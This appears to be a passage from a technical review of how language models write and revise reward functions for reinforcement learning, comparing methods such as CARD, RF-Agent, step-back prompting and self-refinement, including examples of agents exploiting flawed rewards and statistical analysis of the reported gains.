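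A less obvious weakness is that dividing by length, which keeps the comparison fair to quick successes, also hides rewards that encourage an agent to waste time. Under the key-and-door reward with its forward bonus, the direct route earns 0.092 per step and circling earns only 0.010, so the reward passes easily, with or without discounting. An agent trained on it can still learn to circle, because training maximises the total reward, not the average per step.

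Passing the test also doesn't mean that an agent can learn from the reward. The sparse task reward in the key-and-door world would score perfectly, because it ranks every success above every failure.

### What CARD saves

CARD used an average of 14,182 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) per task, while Eureka used 662,883, about 47 times as many. The difference comes mainly from how often each method asked GPT-4 for code, rather than from the preference test. CARD asked three times per task, and Eureka asked 96 times in the set-up that Sun and colleagues used.

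The preference test is meant to save training time. One training run took between half an hour and about four hours on the hardware used, depending on the task. In the main experiments, which used two rounds of revision, the test could save at most one run per task, because there were no recordings to test the first reward against and the last reward needed a training run anyway to produce the final agent. Most of the time saved compared with Eureka therefore comes from training on one candidate per round instead of 16.

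On 12 robot tasks, CARD matched or beat the other automated methods despite its smaller search. It did about as well as an expert-written reward, or better, on 10 of the tasks, and clearly better on 3. A third round of revision helped on some of the harder tasks, but performance dropped considerably on two others, pressing a handle sideways and turning on a faucet.

Sun and colleagues also removed the preference feedback, the training statistics and the details of individual attempts, one at a time, on three tasks. Each removal lowered performance. This is evidence that the ranking results help GPT-4 write better code. The experiment doesn't measure how often the test rejects a reward that would have worked, which someone would want to know before using the test to block training runs.

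### Asking the model for a score

On hard tasks, the first few reward functions may all produce agents that score close to zero, in which case the success metric gives no reason to improve one over another. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the language model rate the reward functions itself. The model is prompted to imagine how an expert would carry out the task, describe the movements, and judge how closely the reward function matches that description. Its rating is a number from −1 to 1, called the self-verify score.

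RF-Agent uses the score to guide a tree search. Each node of the tree holds one reward function, the idea behind it and the results of training on it. When the model revises a reward, the new version becomes a child of the old one. To decide which reward to revise next, the search starts at the top of the tree and keeps moving to the child with the highest value until it reaches a node with no children. The value of a child is

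Q + λ × [√(2 ln(N_parent + 1) ÷ N_child) + softmax(v)]

Q reflects the success metric for this reward and its descendants, rescaled from 0 to 1. The square-root term is a bonus for branches the search has rarely visited, where N is the number of visits. The self-verify score is v, and the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The weight λ starts at 0.4 and falls steadily to zero as the search uses up its budget.

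Suppose two sibling rewards have self-verify scores of 0.5 and −0.5. A softmax over the pair gives 0.73 and 0.27, which puts the first reward ahead by 0.4 × 0.46, or about 0.18, at the start of the search. The lead falls to 0.09 halfway through and to zero by the end. Since Q can differ by as much as 1, the self-verify scores can decide between rewards with similar training results but can't outweigh a large difference in those results. They matter most at the start, when there are few training results.

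RF-Agent gets the score for each new reward only after training an agent on it, so a low score doesn't avoid that training run. It only makes the search less likely to train more agents on rewards derived from that one. Gao and colleagues list the number of training runs as a limitation of their method.

For a task in which a simulated four-legged "ant" has to run, all of RF-Agent's model calls together cost 32 cents. The self-verify scores and one other reviewing step account for about 7 cents of that. Tasks from the same simulator took an average of nine hours on a machine with four graphics cards. A model's review therefore costs very little compared with training, but using it to cancel training runs would require knowing how well it predicts their results.

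The published results don't settle whether a model's self-verify score is reliable enough to veto a reward function before training. With the small model GPT-4o-mini and 80 reward functions per method, RF-Agent reached an average normalized score of 1.70 on seven Isaac Gym tasks, compared with 0.63 for Eureka, where 1 equals the human-written rewards. With the larger GPT-4o, the scores were 2.68 and 2.00. But RF-Agent also differs from Eureka in its tree search and the five kinds of revision it asks for, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the self-verify score. Gao and colleagues tested that effect by removing the score on three tasks, and concluded that it helps the search. A score can help a search by being right slightly more often than chance, but it would need to be much more reliable to veto a reward.

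RF-Agent's other reviewing step corrects mismatches between the model's description and its code, a problem that also appeared in Eureka. RF-Agent includes earlier design ideas in later prompts, so a wrong description can mislead the model in the next revision. Once the code runs, the model rewrites the description to match it. Without this step, the final score fell by 4% on the ant task and by 17% on a task where a robot hand turns an object.

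Auto MC-Reward does the opposite when the comments and code disagree. Its Critic treats the comments as the intention and asks the Designer to fix the code. This is the better approach in the "magma" case, because rewriting the comments to match the code would not make the penalty apply, and the agent would still end up in the lava.

### When sixteen drafts disagree

A model also gives away something about its confidence when it answers the same question many times. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, start from the assumption that a model's answers agree more when it knows a task well. In each round, the language model DeepSeek-V3 writes 16 reward functions for the same task. A program compares every component with the components of the other drafts, both as text and by meaning, and treats two as the same if either similarity is above 0.95. The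 uncertainty of a component is roughly

U = 1 − (number of drafts with a matching component ÷ 16)

In the key-and-door task, if 12 of the 16 drafts include a bonus for the key, that bonus would have an uncertainty of 0.25. A penalty for touching walls that appears in only one draft would have an uncertainty of 0.94.

The system uses these comparisons in two ways before training. First, it groups reward functions that are nearly identical as a whole, keeps one from each group at random and discards the rest. Second, it sets the number of training runs for tuning the weights of each remaining function, with more runs for those with higher uncertainty, up to ten each. The tuning uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and uses it to choose the next one.

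So an unusual draft gets more training. Yang and colleagues found that components with an uncertainty above 0.9 were often missing from the human-written rewards, and some were valuable. In a task where a robot hand turns an object, one such component was a penalty on the object's spinning speed, and agents trained without it did worse. A filter that removed components missing from the other drafts would have removed this penalty. Yang and colleagues also tried a stricter duplicate filter on another robot-hand task. When they lowered the similarity threshold from 0.95 to 0.90, the system discarded more drafts, including good ones, and the final score fell.

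Agreement among drafts doesn't guarantee quality either, because comparing them can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If all 16 drafts rewarded the agent for every step forward, that bonus would have an uncertainty of zero even if it were a mistake.

Across 35 tasks in three benchmarks, the system reached its best results with 52.4% as many training runs as Eureka. It also outperformed Eureka when both had the same number of runs, with a success rate of 67.5% compared with 46.6% on the two-handed Dexterity tasks. Much of this improvement may come from tuning the weights separately. When Yang and colleagues ran Eureka, performance got worse during the search on 23% of the Isaac Gym tasks, and in three quarters of those cases the model had changed only the numbers in the code. On one task it alternated between the same few settings without improving. Auto MC-Reward avoids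 this problem by fixing the magnitudes, while Yang and colleagues use an optimiser to set the numbers.

To isolate the effect of comparing drafts, the researchers removed only that part. On six tasks, the reduced version reached similar success to the full one but needed more training runs. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) measures the benefit in a closely related system, which needed 20% fewer training iterations with uncertainty scores than without them.

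Mo's system, by contrast, treats an uncertain component as ambiguous, has the model write alternatives, and keeps the most consistent one. This would tend to remove the kind of unusual component that Yang and colleagues found useful. Both systems save training runs even though they respond to disagreement in opposite ways, which suggests that the saving has little to do with spotting bad rewards. A simpler explanation is that many drafts in a batch are repeats, and training on a repeat adds very little.

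## What does "take a step back" prompting add to reward design?

Step-back prompting has a model state the general principle behind a problem before solving the particular case. In reward design, the model does this before writing any code, which might prevent mistakes that all of its drafts would otherwise share.

### From a principle to an answer

*Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for answering questions and did not involve reward functions. In one example, the question is what happens to the pressure of an ideal gas if its temperature doubles and its volume grows eightfold. In the first stage, abstraction, the model identifies the relevant principle, the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. In the second stage, reasoning, the model receives a new prompt containing the question, the principle and an instruction to solve the problem by following the principle.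 Since P = nRT/V, the pressure falls to 2/8, or a quarter, of its original value.

In the first stage, the model turns a factual question into a broader one. For example, if the question is which school Estella Leopold attended between August and November 1954, the broader question is about her education history. A search program retrieves text on that history, and the model uses the dates in it to identify the school.

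Decomposition splits one question into several smaller ones, whereas many different questions can share the same step-back question. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) applies decomposition to reward design, splitting a task into short subtasks before writing the rewards. For the key-and-door task, that might give one reward for reaching the key, one for the door and one for the goal. The model would still have to decide whether to reward walking forward during each subtask, which is a question about principles.

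### Results on 2023 models

Zheng and colleagues tested the method mainly on PaLM-2L, a Google model. They compared it with the plain question, with chain-of-thought prompting (telling the model to think step by step) and, for factual questions, with ordinary retrieval of documents:

| Test | Plain question | Chain of thought | Retrieval only | Step-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school physics | 66.4% | 65.0% | not used | 73.2% |
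| High-school chemistry | 70.9% | 75.3% | not used | 81.8% |
| TimeQA (facts tied to dates) | 41.5% | 40.8% | 57.4% | 68.7% |
| MuSiQue (facts to be combined) | 35.5% | 38.7% | 39.6% | 42.8% |

The paper's main reported gains are 7, 11, 27 and 7 percentage points over asking the question directly. But on the last two tests, TimeQA and MuSiQue, the step-back version also uses retrieval, and its gains over retrieval alone are about 11 and 3 points.

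Step-back prompting had a smaller advantage for GPT-4, which improved when told to think step by step (chain of thought). In physics, it scored 82.9% with chain of thought and 84.5% with step-back prompting, a difference of two or three questions on a test of 151. In chemistry, the scores were 85.3% and 85.6%. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, PaLM-2L did equally well with either method. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the principles behind these problems, such as addition, are too simple to need stating.

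"Take a Step Back" reports that step-back prompting corrected some of PaLM-2L's physics answers (20.5%) and spoiled others (11.9%). These percentages are consistent with the overall gain in accuracy only if they are shares of all the test questions, or about 31 and 18 questions. More than 90% of the remaining errors occurred in the second stage, after the model had found a suitable principle. In reward design, the second stage is writing the code. GPT-4 made a similar mistake in Eureka when it correctly proposed a change to the rotation term but wrote code that did the opposite.

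### The key-and-door task with and without a step back

Before requesting reward code, a user could usefully ask the model what separates progress on the task from mere activity, and what shortcuts a reward for the task could encourage. In a second prompt, the user would then ask for code that takes the answers into account.

The table below is an invented example, not model output. The direct answer is the flawed reward function from the start of the report.

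| | Direct answer | Step-back answer |
|---|---|---|
| Written before the code | Nothing | Progress means having fewer squares to walk to the next target: the key, then the door, then the goal. Turning and walking are only activity. If the agent can collect a reward without getting closer, it may never finish. |
| Key and door | 0.20 and 0.25, once each | 0.20 and 0.25, once each |
| Movement | 0.02 for every forward action | 0.02 for each square closer to the next target, −0.02 for each square farther away |
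| Total for the direct route, 18 steps | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Total for circling, 640 steps | 6.40 | 0 |
| Total for pressing against a wall, 640 steps | 12.80 | 0 |

The two functions give the same total for the direct route, where each of the 12 forward moves brings the agent one square closer to its next target. They differ on the shortcuts. Under the step-back version, an agent that walks in a circle loses as much by moving away as it gained by moving closer, and an agent facing a wall gets no closer. This version also guides the agent before it finds the key. The target must never move back to an earlier stage, or the agent might find a way to repeat a stage and collect the reward for approaching the same target again.

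A model might not produce the right-hand column when asked. It might state the principle and then ignore it, or write the better function without stepping back. The first stage is useful only if it makes good code more likely.

The question about shortcuts requires the model to identify them itself, so it is a different intervention from a prompt in which people list known failure types.

### Before writing or during critique

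The same questions can also come after an agent has trained on the reward. Given the circling agent's results, a critic with an ordinary revision prompt would evaluate how large the forward bonus should be, while one with a step-back prompt would evaluate whether walking forward should earn a reward at all. This could be valuable in later rounds, when models mostly adjust coefficients.

Stepping back can also draw attention to what the measurements leave out. When the humanoid threw the package it was meant to push gently, a critic could have asked which task requirement the measurements didn't cover. The word "gently" is in the task description, although someone would still have to measure gentleness.

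If the model steps back before writing the reward function, it has no earlier code to defend, but it also has no evidence about how an agent will respond. During critique it has that evidence, but its context may also contain its own argument for the old objective. Questioning the objective every round is also risky, because a critic looking for a deeper fault could discard a useful term, such as the door bonus, when the agent only needs more training.

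### Systems that analyse the task before coding

*VIRAL* (2025) describes a reward-design system that explicitly uses step-back prompting. A critic model writes the step-back prompt for a second model, which writes the code. The critic therefore shapes the reward before there is any code to review. Auto MC-Reward achieves part of this effect with one model by requiring it to write out its reasoning at the top of the code.

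*LearningFlow* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trains simulated cars to overtake or merge into traffic, also separates analysis from writing the reward code. One copy of GPT-4o, the reward analyst, receives a description of the task, the available variables and any training results so far. It lists the reward's goals, explains why each matters and suggests a range of values. Another copy uses this list to write the code. A second pair of copies chooses how much traffic the car should face at each stage of training.

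In one printed example, the analyst recommends a penalty of 80 to 100 for a collision and a reward of 0.1 to 1 per time step for progress, so that the progress reward is too small to overshadow the rewards for single events. This principle is right for avoiding the forward-bonus problem, but whether the values satisfy it depends on how many steps a drive lasts. At 1 per step, 100 steps of progress would cancel out even a 100-point collision penalty.

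Peng and colleagues also show a reward that GPT-4o wrote without the analyst. Its speed term could add up to more than the reward for finishing, which encourages reckless driving, and it reversed the effect of traffic density. In the heaviest traffic, the success rate for overtaking was 85% with the analysts and 69% without them. For merging, it was 87% with them and 72% without. Each figure comes from 100 tests. On empty roads, both versions always succeeded.

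The differences are large, but the comparison removed both the traffic analyst and the reward analyst, so some of the improvement may come from a better order of training. The reward analyst also runs again during training with new results, so the experiment does not separate the effect of analysis before writing from the effect of analysis during critique.

*DEBATE2CREATE* (2026) puts the analysis into the same prompt as the request for code. One copy of GPT-5.2 designs a simulated robot's body, and another criticises the design and writes a reward for it. Before writing, the second copy has to consider the body's main features, what makes it hard to control, and its strengths and weaknesses for the task. It may then output only code, with a comment of at most two sentences. Any longer analysis stays in the model's internal reasoning, so there is no separate statement of principles for a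 later prompt to use or a critic to check.

The critique can still raise questions about the objective. For a four-legged robot, the reward writer warned that rewarding raw forward speed could produce "pogo-stick vertical bounce" and fragile movement. The other copy responded by enlarging the robot's torso and widening its stance, and the score rose by 8%. The score measures distance from the starting point, added up over the attempt, and the models cannot change how it is calculated.

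On the standard robot bodies, Debate2Create's final rewards beat the hand-written rewards on four of five tasks, by 4% to 29%, and did about 2% worse on the fifth. The full system scored 18% to 35% higher than the best of 80 designs generated without feedback. Other experiments removed the separate roles, the revision of designs or the panel of model judges, but none removed the questions that come before the code.

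### The closest thing to a controlled test

*OCALM* (Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of a first stage. In the study, a language model wrote rewards for four Atari games. In the full version, the model first wrote small functions for the important relationships between objects, such as whether a chicken had collided with a car, and then used them in the reward. In the reduced version, it wrote the reward directly.

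The first stage helped a lot in Freeway and Seaquest, where agents trained on the direct version failed to learn. It made no difference in Pong or Skiing. But the direct version also skipped a later step that rescaled the reward. In Freeway, the agents failed because of a bug that kept the code from identifying the chicken the player controls. Kaufmann and colleagues think the first stage may help to avoid such bugs, but they say this needs more research. They trained each agent with three random seeds, which shows how much training varies, but not how often newly generated code would contain the same bug.

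The relational functions are also more concrete than a principle. A function that detects collisions is useful in the model's code, but it doesn't specify which behaviour deserves a reward.

Some comparisons of "reasoning prompts" instead test which earlier rewards the model is shown when it revises. *PCGRLLM* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent to build small game levels that match a story, such as one in which the player meets bats on the way to a key and a door. It compared three ways of organising revisions. A chain always revises the latest reward, a tree returns to the highest-scoring one, and a graph also shows the model two other good rewards. After six rounds with GPT-4o, accuracy out of 1 was 0.156 for the chain, 0.329 for the tree and 0.076 for the graph.

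With Llama 3.2 and the full system, the order changed, with the chain at 0.472, the graph at 0.383 and the tree at 0.363. None of these methods involves prompting the model for a principle, so the results are only weak evidence about stepping back. The tree also relied on a good measure of success. Its final accuracy was only 0.071 when GPT-4o, rather than a fixed rule, scored the levels.

In another, more relevant experiment, Baek and colleagues gave GPT-4o either specific feedback on the levels its reward had produced, two lines of general tips, or no feedback. Over six rounds, accuracy rose from 0.033 to 0.156 with specific feedback, compared with changes from 0.034 to 0.031 with general tips and from 0.086 to 0.099 with no feedback. Fixed tips aren't the same as principles that a model works out from the task, but the result suggests that advice doesn't help just because it is general.

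A proper test would use the same model, tasks and training budget, and change only whether the model states a principle first. It would also need a control prompt of similar length, in case any extra thinking helps. None of the experiments above does this for reward code, so the effect of step-back prompting on reward design is unknown. Such a test is feasible, since *Text2Touch* (2025), a study of robot hands that turn objects by touch, generated 100 reward functions for each of 20 combinations of model and prompting strategy.

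### Models that already reason at length

Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they may identify the relevant principle without a special prompt. This would make step-back prompting less useful. In 2023, it improved GPT-4's results only slightly over chain-of-thought prompting, which is consistent with this. But more reasoning doesn't always help. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) estimated reward functions from artificial data that language models generated about people using digital health programmes. Chain-of-thought prompting improved the estimates for some studies and models and worsened them for others.

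In *RLAD*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can learn to produce and use abstractions, which in this paper are short hints about a method, a useful fact or a common mistake. For a problem about the divisors of 2025, one hint is to represent each divisor by the exponents of its prime factors.

Their method trains two models together. One writes hints and earns reward according to how often the other then solves the problem, and a separate check rejects hints that give away the answer. The solver earns reward only on problems that come with a hint, so it has to learn to use them. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, versions of the small model Qwen3-1.7B scored as follows:

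| Solver | Without hints | With hints, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.8% | 36.3% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 37.9% | 34.9% |
| After training with hints | 38.0% | 42.5% |

Hints made the second solver worse. On an easier competition, AMC 2023, they also lowered the original model's score from 86.4% to 78.0%. In earlier tests with untrained hint writers, most combinations of models and hints brought no gain. But the trained hints raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model that already reasons at length, from 80.4% to 85.8%.

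These results show that a good abstraction can still help a strong reasoning model, at least in mathematics, but not that asking the model to take a step back will produce one. Qu and colleagues had to train the hint writer, starting with hints that o4-mini made by summarising several attempts at each problem. If the same applies to reward design, a model may find better principles after seeing some agents fail than by reading the task description alone.

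The latest version of Song and Zheng's *A Survey of Query Optimization in Large Language Models* (2024), which covers work up to early 2026, lists step-back prompting as one of many ways to make a search query more abstract. They recommend abstraction for questions that require inference from several sources, and see little use for it on simple factual ones. By that standard, step-back prompting should suit reward design for tasks with several stages and possible shortcuts better than for a task with one obvious measure of progress.

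### When the principle is wrong

In *RLAD*, a bad hint lowers the solver's score, so training discourages it. A step-back prompt for reward design usually has no such test. The model reads the task, states a principle and then writes the code, so a misreading of the task carries into both the principle and the code.

Suppose a model treats MiniGrid's action 0, "turn left", as "move left", and a "take a step back" prompt then leads it to the sensible principle of rewarding the agent for moving towards the key. When the key is on the left side of the grid, the model's reward code gives the agent 0.02 each time it takes action 0. The agent can then collect 12.80 by turning on the spot for 640 steps, without getting closer to the key.

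The same model then reviews the code. It checks whether the code rewards only moves towards the key, reads the line about action 0, and concludes that it does. Writing down the principle has made the code look better justified, because the code matches the principle exactly under the model's mistaken reading of action 0. A list of what each action does, placed next to the code, would give the model a chance to notice the error.

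Training would expose this particular mistake, since the agent's success rate would stay at zero, but it would not expose a misreading if the success metric had the same flaw. Suppose a model takes "push the package gently to the target" to mean "get the package to the target", and the metric only checks whether the package arrives. An agent that throws the package to the target would then satisfy the model's principle, its reward code and the metric.

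## Does critique improve the reward, or do extra attempts explain the gain?

When a revised reward function works better than the first draft, the critique is only one possible reason. In the key-and-door run that Wang and colleagues logged, an agent trained with the first draft for 500 attempts succeeded 29% of the time, and one trained with the revised version for 3,000 attempts succeeded 99% of the time. The log has no result for the first draft after 3,000 attempts.

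Revision may improve the reward for reasons other than the critique. A system that revises three times has written four reward functions, so it has had four chances to produce a good one. Revision prompts also tend to contain advice that the first prompt lacked, such as a warning against bonuses at every step, and that advice might have produced good code on the first attempt. Eureka's ablation left revision in place, so it doesn't rule out either explanation. Wang and colleagues' paper includes a control for each, and the controls weaken its main result considerably.

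### Diagnosis by fixed rules

In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a reward function and an agent trains on it for 500 attempts, called a probe run. If the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, revision stops. Otherwise an ordinary program compares the results with fixed thresholds:

| Result of the probe run | Warning to the model |
|---|---|
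| Average reward above 0.5, success below 20% | Reward hacking |
| Average reward below 0.1, success below 10% | Shaping too weak |
| Success between 10% and 70% and no longer improving after 1,000 attempts | Learning has stalled |

The stall warning can't appear in a probe of 500 attempts, so only the other two warnings matter here. The model receives its old code, the success rate, the average reward, any warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes, then writes a new version. The rules supply the diagnosis, and the model has to identify which lines of its code are responsible. After at most three revisions, a new agent trains on the final reward for 3,000 attempts.

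The fixed list reflects faults that the researchers found in first drafts. One was reward flooding, in which a small reward paid at every step adds up until it outweighs the reward for finishing. Their example is the 0.02 forward bonus that led the agent to circle. Another was misreading details of the environment, such as its action numbers or the information available to the reward code. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent, although this was hard to distinguish from an agent failing to learn for other reasons.

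No rule tests for a misread action number, and only the fixed list mentions it. Much of this problem came from the original prompt. When the researchers later gave the models a complete description of the interface, every first and final draft passed an automatic check for invalid actions and undocumented fields.

In the logged run, the final version dropped the first draft's bonus for every step spent holding the key, kept one-time rewards for the key and the door, and added a penalty for going 60 steps without moving.

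### One draft against three revisions

Wang and colleagues report their clearest gains on DoorKey-8×8, where the agent has to open a door with a key, and KeyCorridor, where it has to search rooms along a corridor for the key to a locked room. The table gives average success over the last 100 attempts. Most results use ten random seeds, each with its own generated reward.

| Method | Drafts | Training attempts | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
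|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 3,000 | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| One draft | 1 | 3,000 | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| One draft, longer training | 1 | 4,500 | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Best of three drafts | 3 | 4,500 | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revision from numbers only | up to 4 | up to 4,500 | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revision from numbers and the fixed list | up to 4 | up to 4,500 | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Full refinement, with warnings | up to 4 | up to 4,500 | 97.6% | 86.7% |

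Refinement beats a single draft by 39 points on DoorKey and 55 on KeyCorridor. But on a task where the agent has to get past lava, refined rewards led to 54.4% success, compared with 64.4% for the plain task reward.

Longer training explains none of the DoorKey gain, but on KeyCorridor it raises the single draft from 31.2% to 54.8%, closing more than 40% of the gap. This control slightly favors the single draft because one agent gets all 4,500 attempts, while refinement uses up to 1,500 of them on probe agents that it then discards.

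Extra drafts explain much more on DoorKey. Results from single drafts vary by a standard deviation of 47 points around the average of 58%, so most drafts lead to either near-total success or near-total failure. Suppose that each draft independently has a 58.3% chance of being good, and that a probe run reliably identifies a good one. The chance of at least one good draft in three is

1 − (1 − 0.583)³ = 0.927

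If the drafts are independent, the best of three should succeed 92.7% of the time, and the measured figure is 92.3%. The best of four should succeed 97.0% of the time, almost the same as the 97.6% achieved with refinement. On this task, asking for fresh code until something works could account for nearly the whole gain.

The same calculation predicts 67% for the best of three on KeyCorridor and 78% for the best of four. Refinement reached 86.7%, which is higher than both predictions and 26.6 points above the measured best of three. But the 95% confidence interval for that 26.6-point difference runs from −2.6 to 54.8 points, so the results from ten seeds don't rule out that the two methods are equally good.

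Revising from numbers alone worked surprisingly badly. The prompt contained the model's old code, the success rate and the average reward, with an instruction to write something better. On KeyCorridor the result was worse than a single draft. Revising poor code without knowing what is wrong with it may be less useful than starting again.

Adding the same fixed list of mistakes in every round recovered much of the loss. Warnings chosen for the particular run added 10 more points on DoorKey and 16 on KeyCorridor, but neither gain is distinguishable from chance. The DoorKey difference comes from a single seed, which reached 1% with the fixed list and 100% with the warnings. Without that seed, both versions average about 97%.

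### Giving the first draft the same advice

If a fixed list of advice produces so much of the gain, the model could have it before writing any code. Wang and colleagues tested this with Haiku and two stronger models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They gave every model the full interface description and the advice at the start, then trained agents on each model's first draft and on a revision of that same code, using the same ten seeds for both.

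| Model | Task | First draft | Revised | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
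| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

The researchers corrected for multiple tests because six comparisons increase the probability of finding a large difference by chance. None of the six differences remained statistically significant after the correction.

The experiment doesn't establish that revision helps, but it could easily have missed a real benefit. For example, on KeyCorridor, revision improved four of Opus 5's seeds and left the other six unchanged. If each change were equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, all four would go in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. The correction multiplies this by six, giving 0.75. To get below the usual threshold of 0.05, at least eight of the ten seeds would have had to improve, with none getting worse. Opus's first drafts were already too good for that many seeds to improve.

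Haiku's KeyCorridor results also show how unstable these averages are. Refinement reached 86.7% in the main experiment, 55.2% in a five-seed rerun and 46.5% here, with the better prompt. In another test, the researchers removed the rule for stalled learning, and success dropped from 71% to 18% over three seeds. The rule couldn't have triggered a warning in those runs, so the drop was presumably chance.

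A small population search can be compared with refinement on an equal budget, since both use four model calls and 4,500 training attempts, and both received the full advice. In the search, Haiku writes two drafts, the system keeps the one that does better in a short probe, and Haiku revises it twice using only the numbers. Full training then uses the best of the four. The search averaged 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for refinement. Neither difference is statistically clear. The result shows that a system can match the rule-based warnings by keeping its best draft, but it doesn't show that revision is useless, because the search also includes revision.

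### False warnings about reward hacking

The warnings can also do harm. Wang and colleagues tried the same rules on two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. These tasks reward the robot at every step for moving forward but don't define success, so the software recorded every attempt as a failure.

The average reward was around 2,000 and the success rate was zero, so the reward-hacking warning appeared in every round. Haiku reasonably followed this mistaken feedback and removed useful terms from its reward.

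Refinement's effect on the final scores is less clear than its mechanism. On HalfCheetah, refinement scored 2,040 and a single draft scored 2,190, but scores varied by several hundred points between seeds. On Hopper, refinement scored slightly higher, 525 to 485. But an agent trained on Hopper's ordinary reward for the same total number of attempts scored 882, so the training used for revision would have been more useful for the agent.

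The researchers then replaced the success rules with ones that check whether the robot's score is falling or flat. The false warnings disappeared, but the scores of 2,215 on HalfCheetah and 472 on Hopper were not a clear improvement over a single draft.

Similar mistakes can occur in a task that does have a goal. Suppose a reward function gives 0.5 for getting the key and 0.5 for opening the door, and midway through training the agent opens the door in most attempts but reaches the goal in only 10%. Its average reward is close to 1, so the rule flags reward hacking, although the agent has learned two of the three stages. A model that acted on this warning might cut the bonuses that got the agent that far.

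### When a better reward function matters

Revising the code can help only if the choice of reward function makes a difference. To measure this, Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five generated reward functions and five training seeds, 25 runs per task. They then estimated how much of the variation came from each source:

| Task | Reward function | Training seed | Remainder |
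|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher (a robot arm reaching for a target) | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The remainder includes combinations that behave unexpectedly, such as a reward that works with one seed and fails with another. The estimates are rough, with an interval for the reward function's share of 66% to 100% on DoorKey and 0% to 90% on KeyCorridor.

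On DoorKey, training almost always fails with a bad reward and succeeds with a good one, so replacing a bad reward should help a great deal. On Hopper, changing the reward would help little, even with a perfect critic. The results are consistent with this difference.

But under the decomposition, any method of finding better code should help, including asking again. Revision would beat a fresh draft on DoorKey only if the old code and its feedback raised the chance of a good draft above the 58% that a fresh draft has, and the variance between drafts doesn't measure that effect.

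### The dispute over self-correction

Researchers had already argued over the same confounds in ordinary question answering. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. They tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks and found an average gain of about 20 percentage points.

The gains were largest where quality was a matter of preference. GPT-4's score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but its score for mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematics was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain in mathematics rose above 5 points. In a sample of failures from mathematics and code optimisation, 94% came from bad feedback and only 6% occurred because the model didn't follow good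 feedback correctly.

Madaan and colleagues tested whether extra drafts explained the gain by comparing the refined output with four independent drafts from ChatGPT. People still preferred the refined output. But four rounds of comments and rewriting can take nine model calls, so the two methods didn't necessarily use the same number of calls.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that several reported successes came from how researchers had set up the comparison. Some systems used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, which protects every correct answer from being changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a common-sense test rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with that help, but fell to 38.1% after one round without it. GPT-4, also without it, fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school arithmetic after two rounds.

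Huang and colleagues also found a problem with the prompt in one *Self-Refine* task, which was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. Revision had raised coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%, but the first prompt hadn't clearly asked for all of them. When they added that instruction, a single call reached 81.8%, and revising those better answers lowered coverage to 75.1%. The fixed list of mistakes in reward design had much the same role as the missing instruction.

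However, a reward designer can legitimately measure whether a trained agent succeeds, whereas there is no point asking a model an exam question whose answer is already known. The negative results therefore apply most directly to critics that read reward code before training. Research on reward design offers little evidence about those critics beyond Auto MC-Reward's small ablation.

### What newer tests found

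Overall accuracy can hide what revision does to individual answers. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted repaired and spoiled answers for 29 open-weight models. The change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − A) × recovery − A × harm

Revision raises accuracy only if it corrects more wrong answers than it makes correct answers wrong, so its effect depends partly on how many first answers were correct. On school arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made 19.1% of its correct ones wrong. Its accuracy rose by 25.5 points because only 17.4% of its first answers were correct. At the same rates, revision would start to lower accuracy once more than about 65% of first answers were correct. Revision reduced accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test.

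For reward code, a system can bring the harm term close to zero by keeping the old version whenever the new one scores worse, provided the success metric is right.

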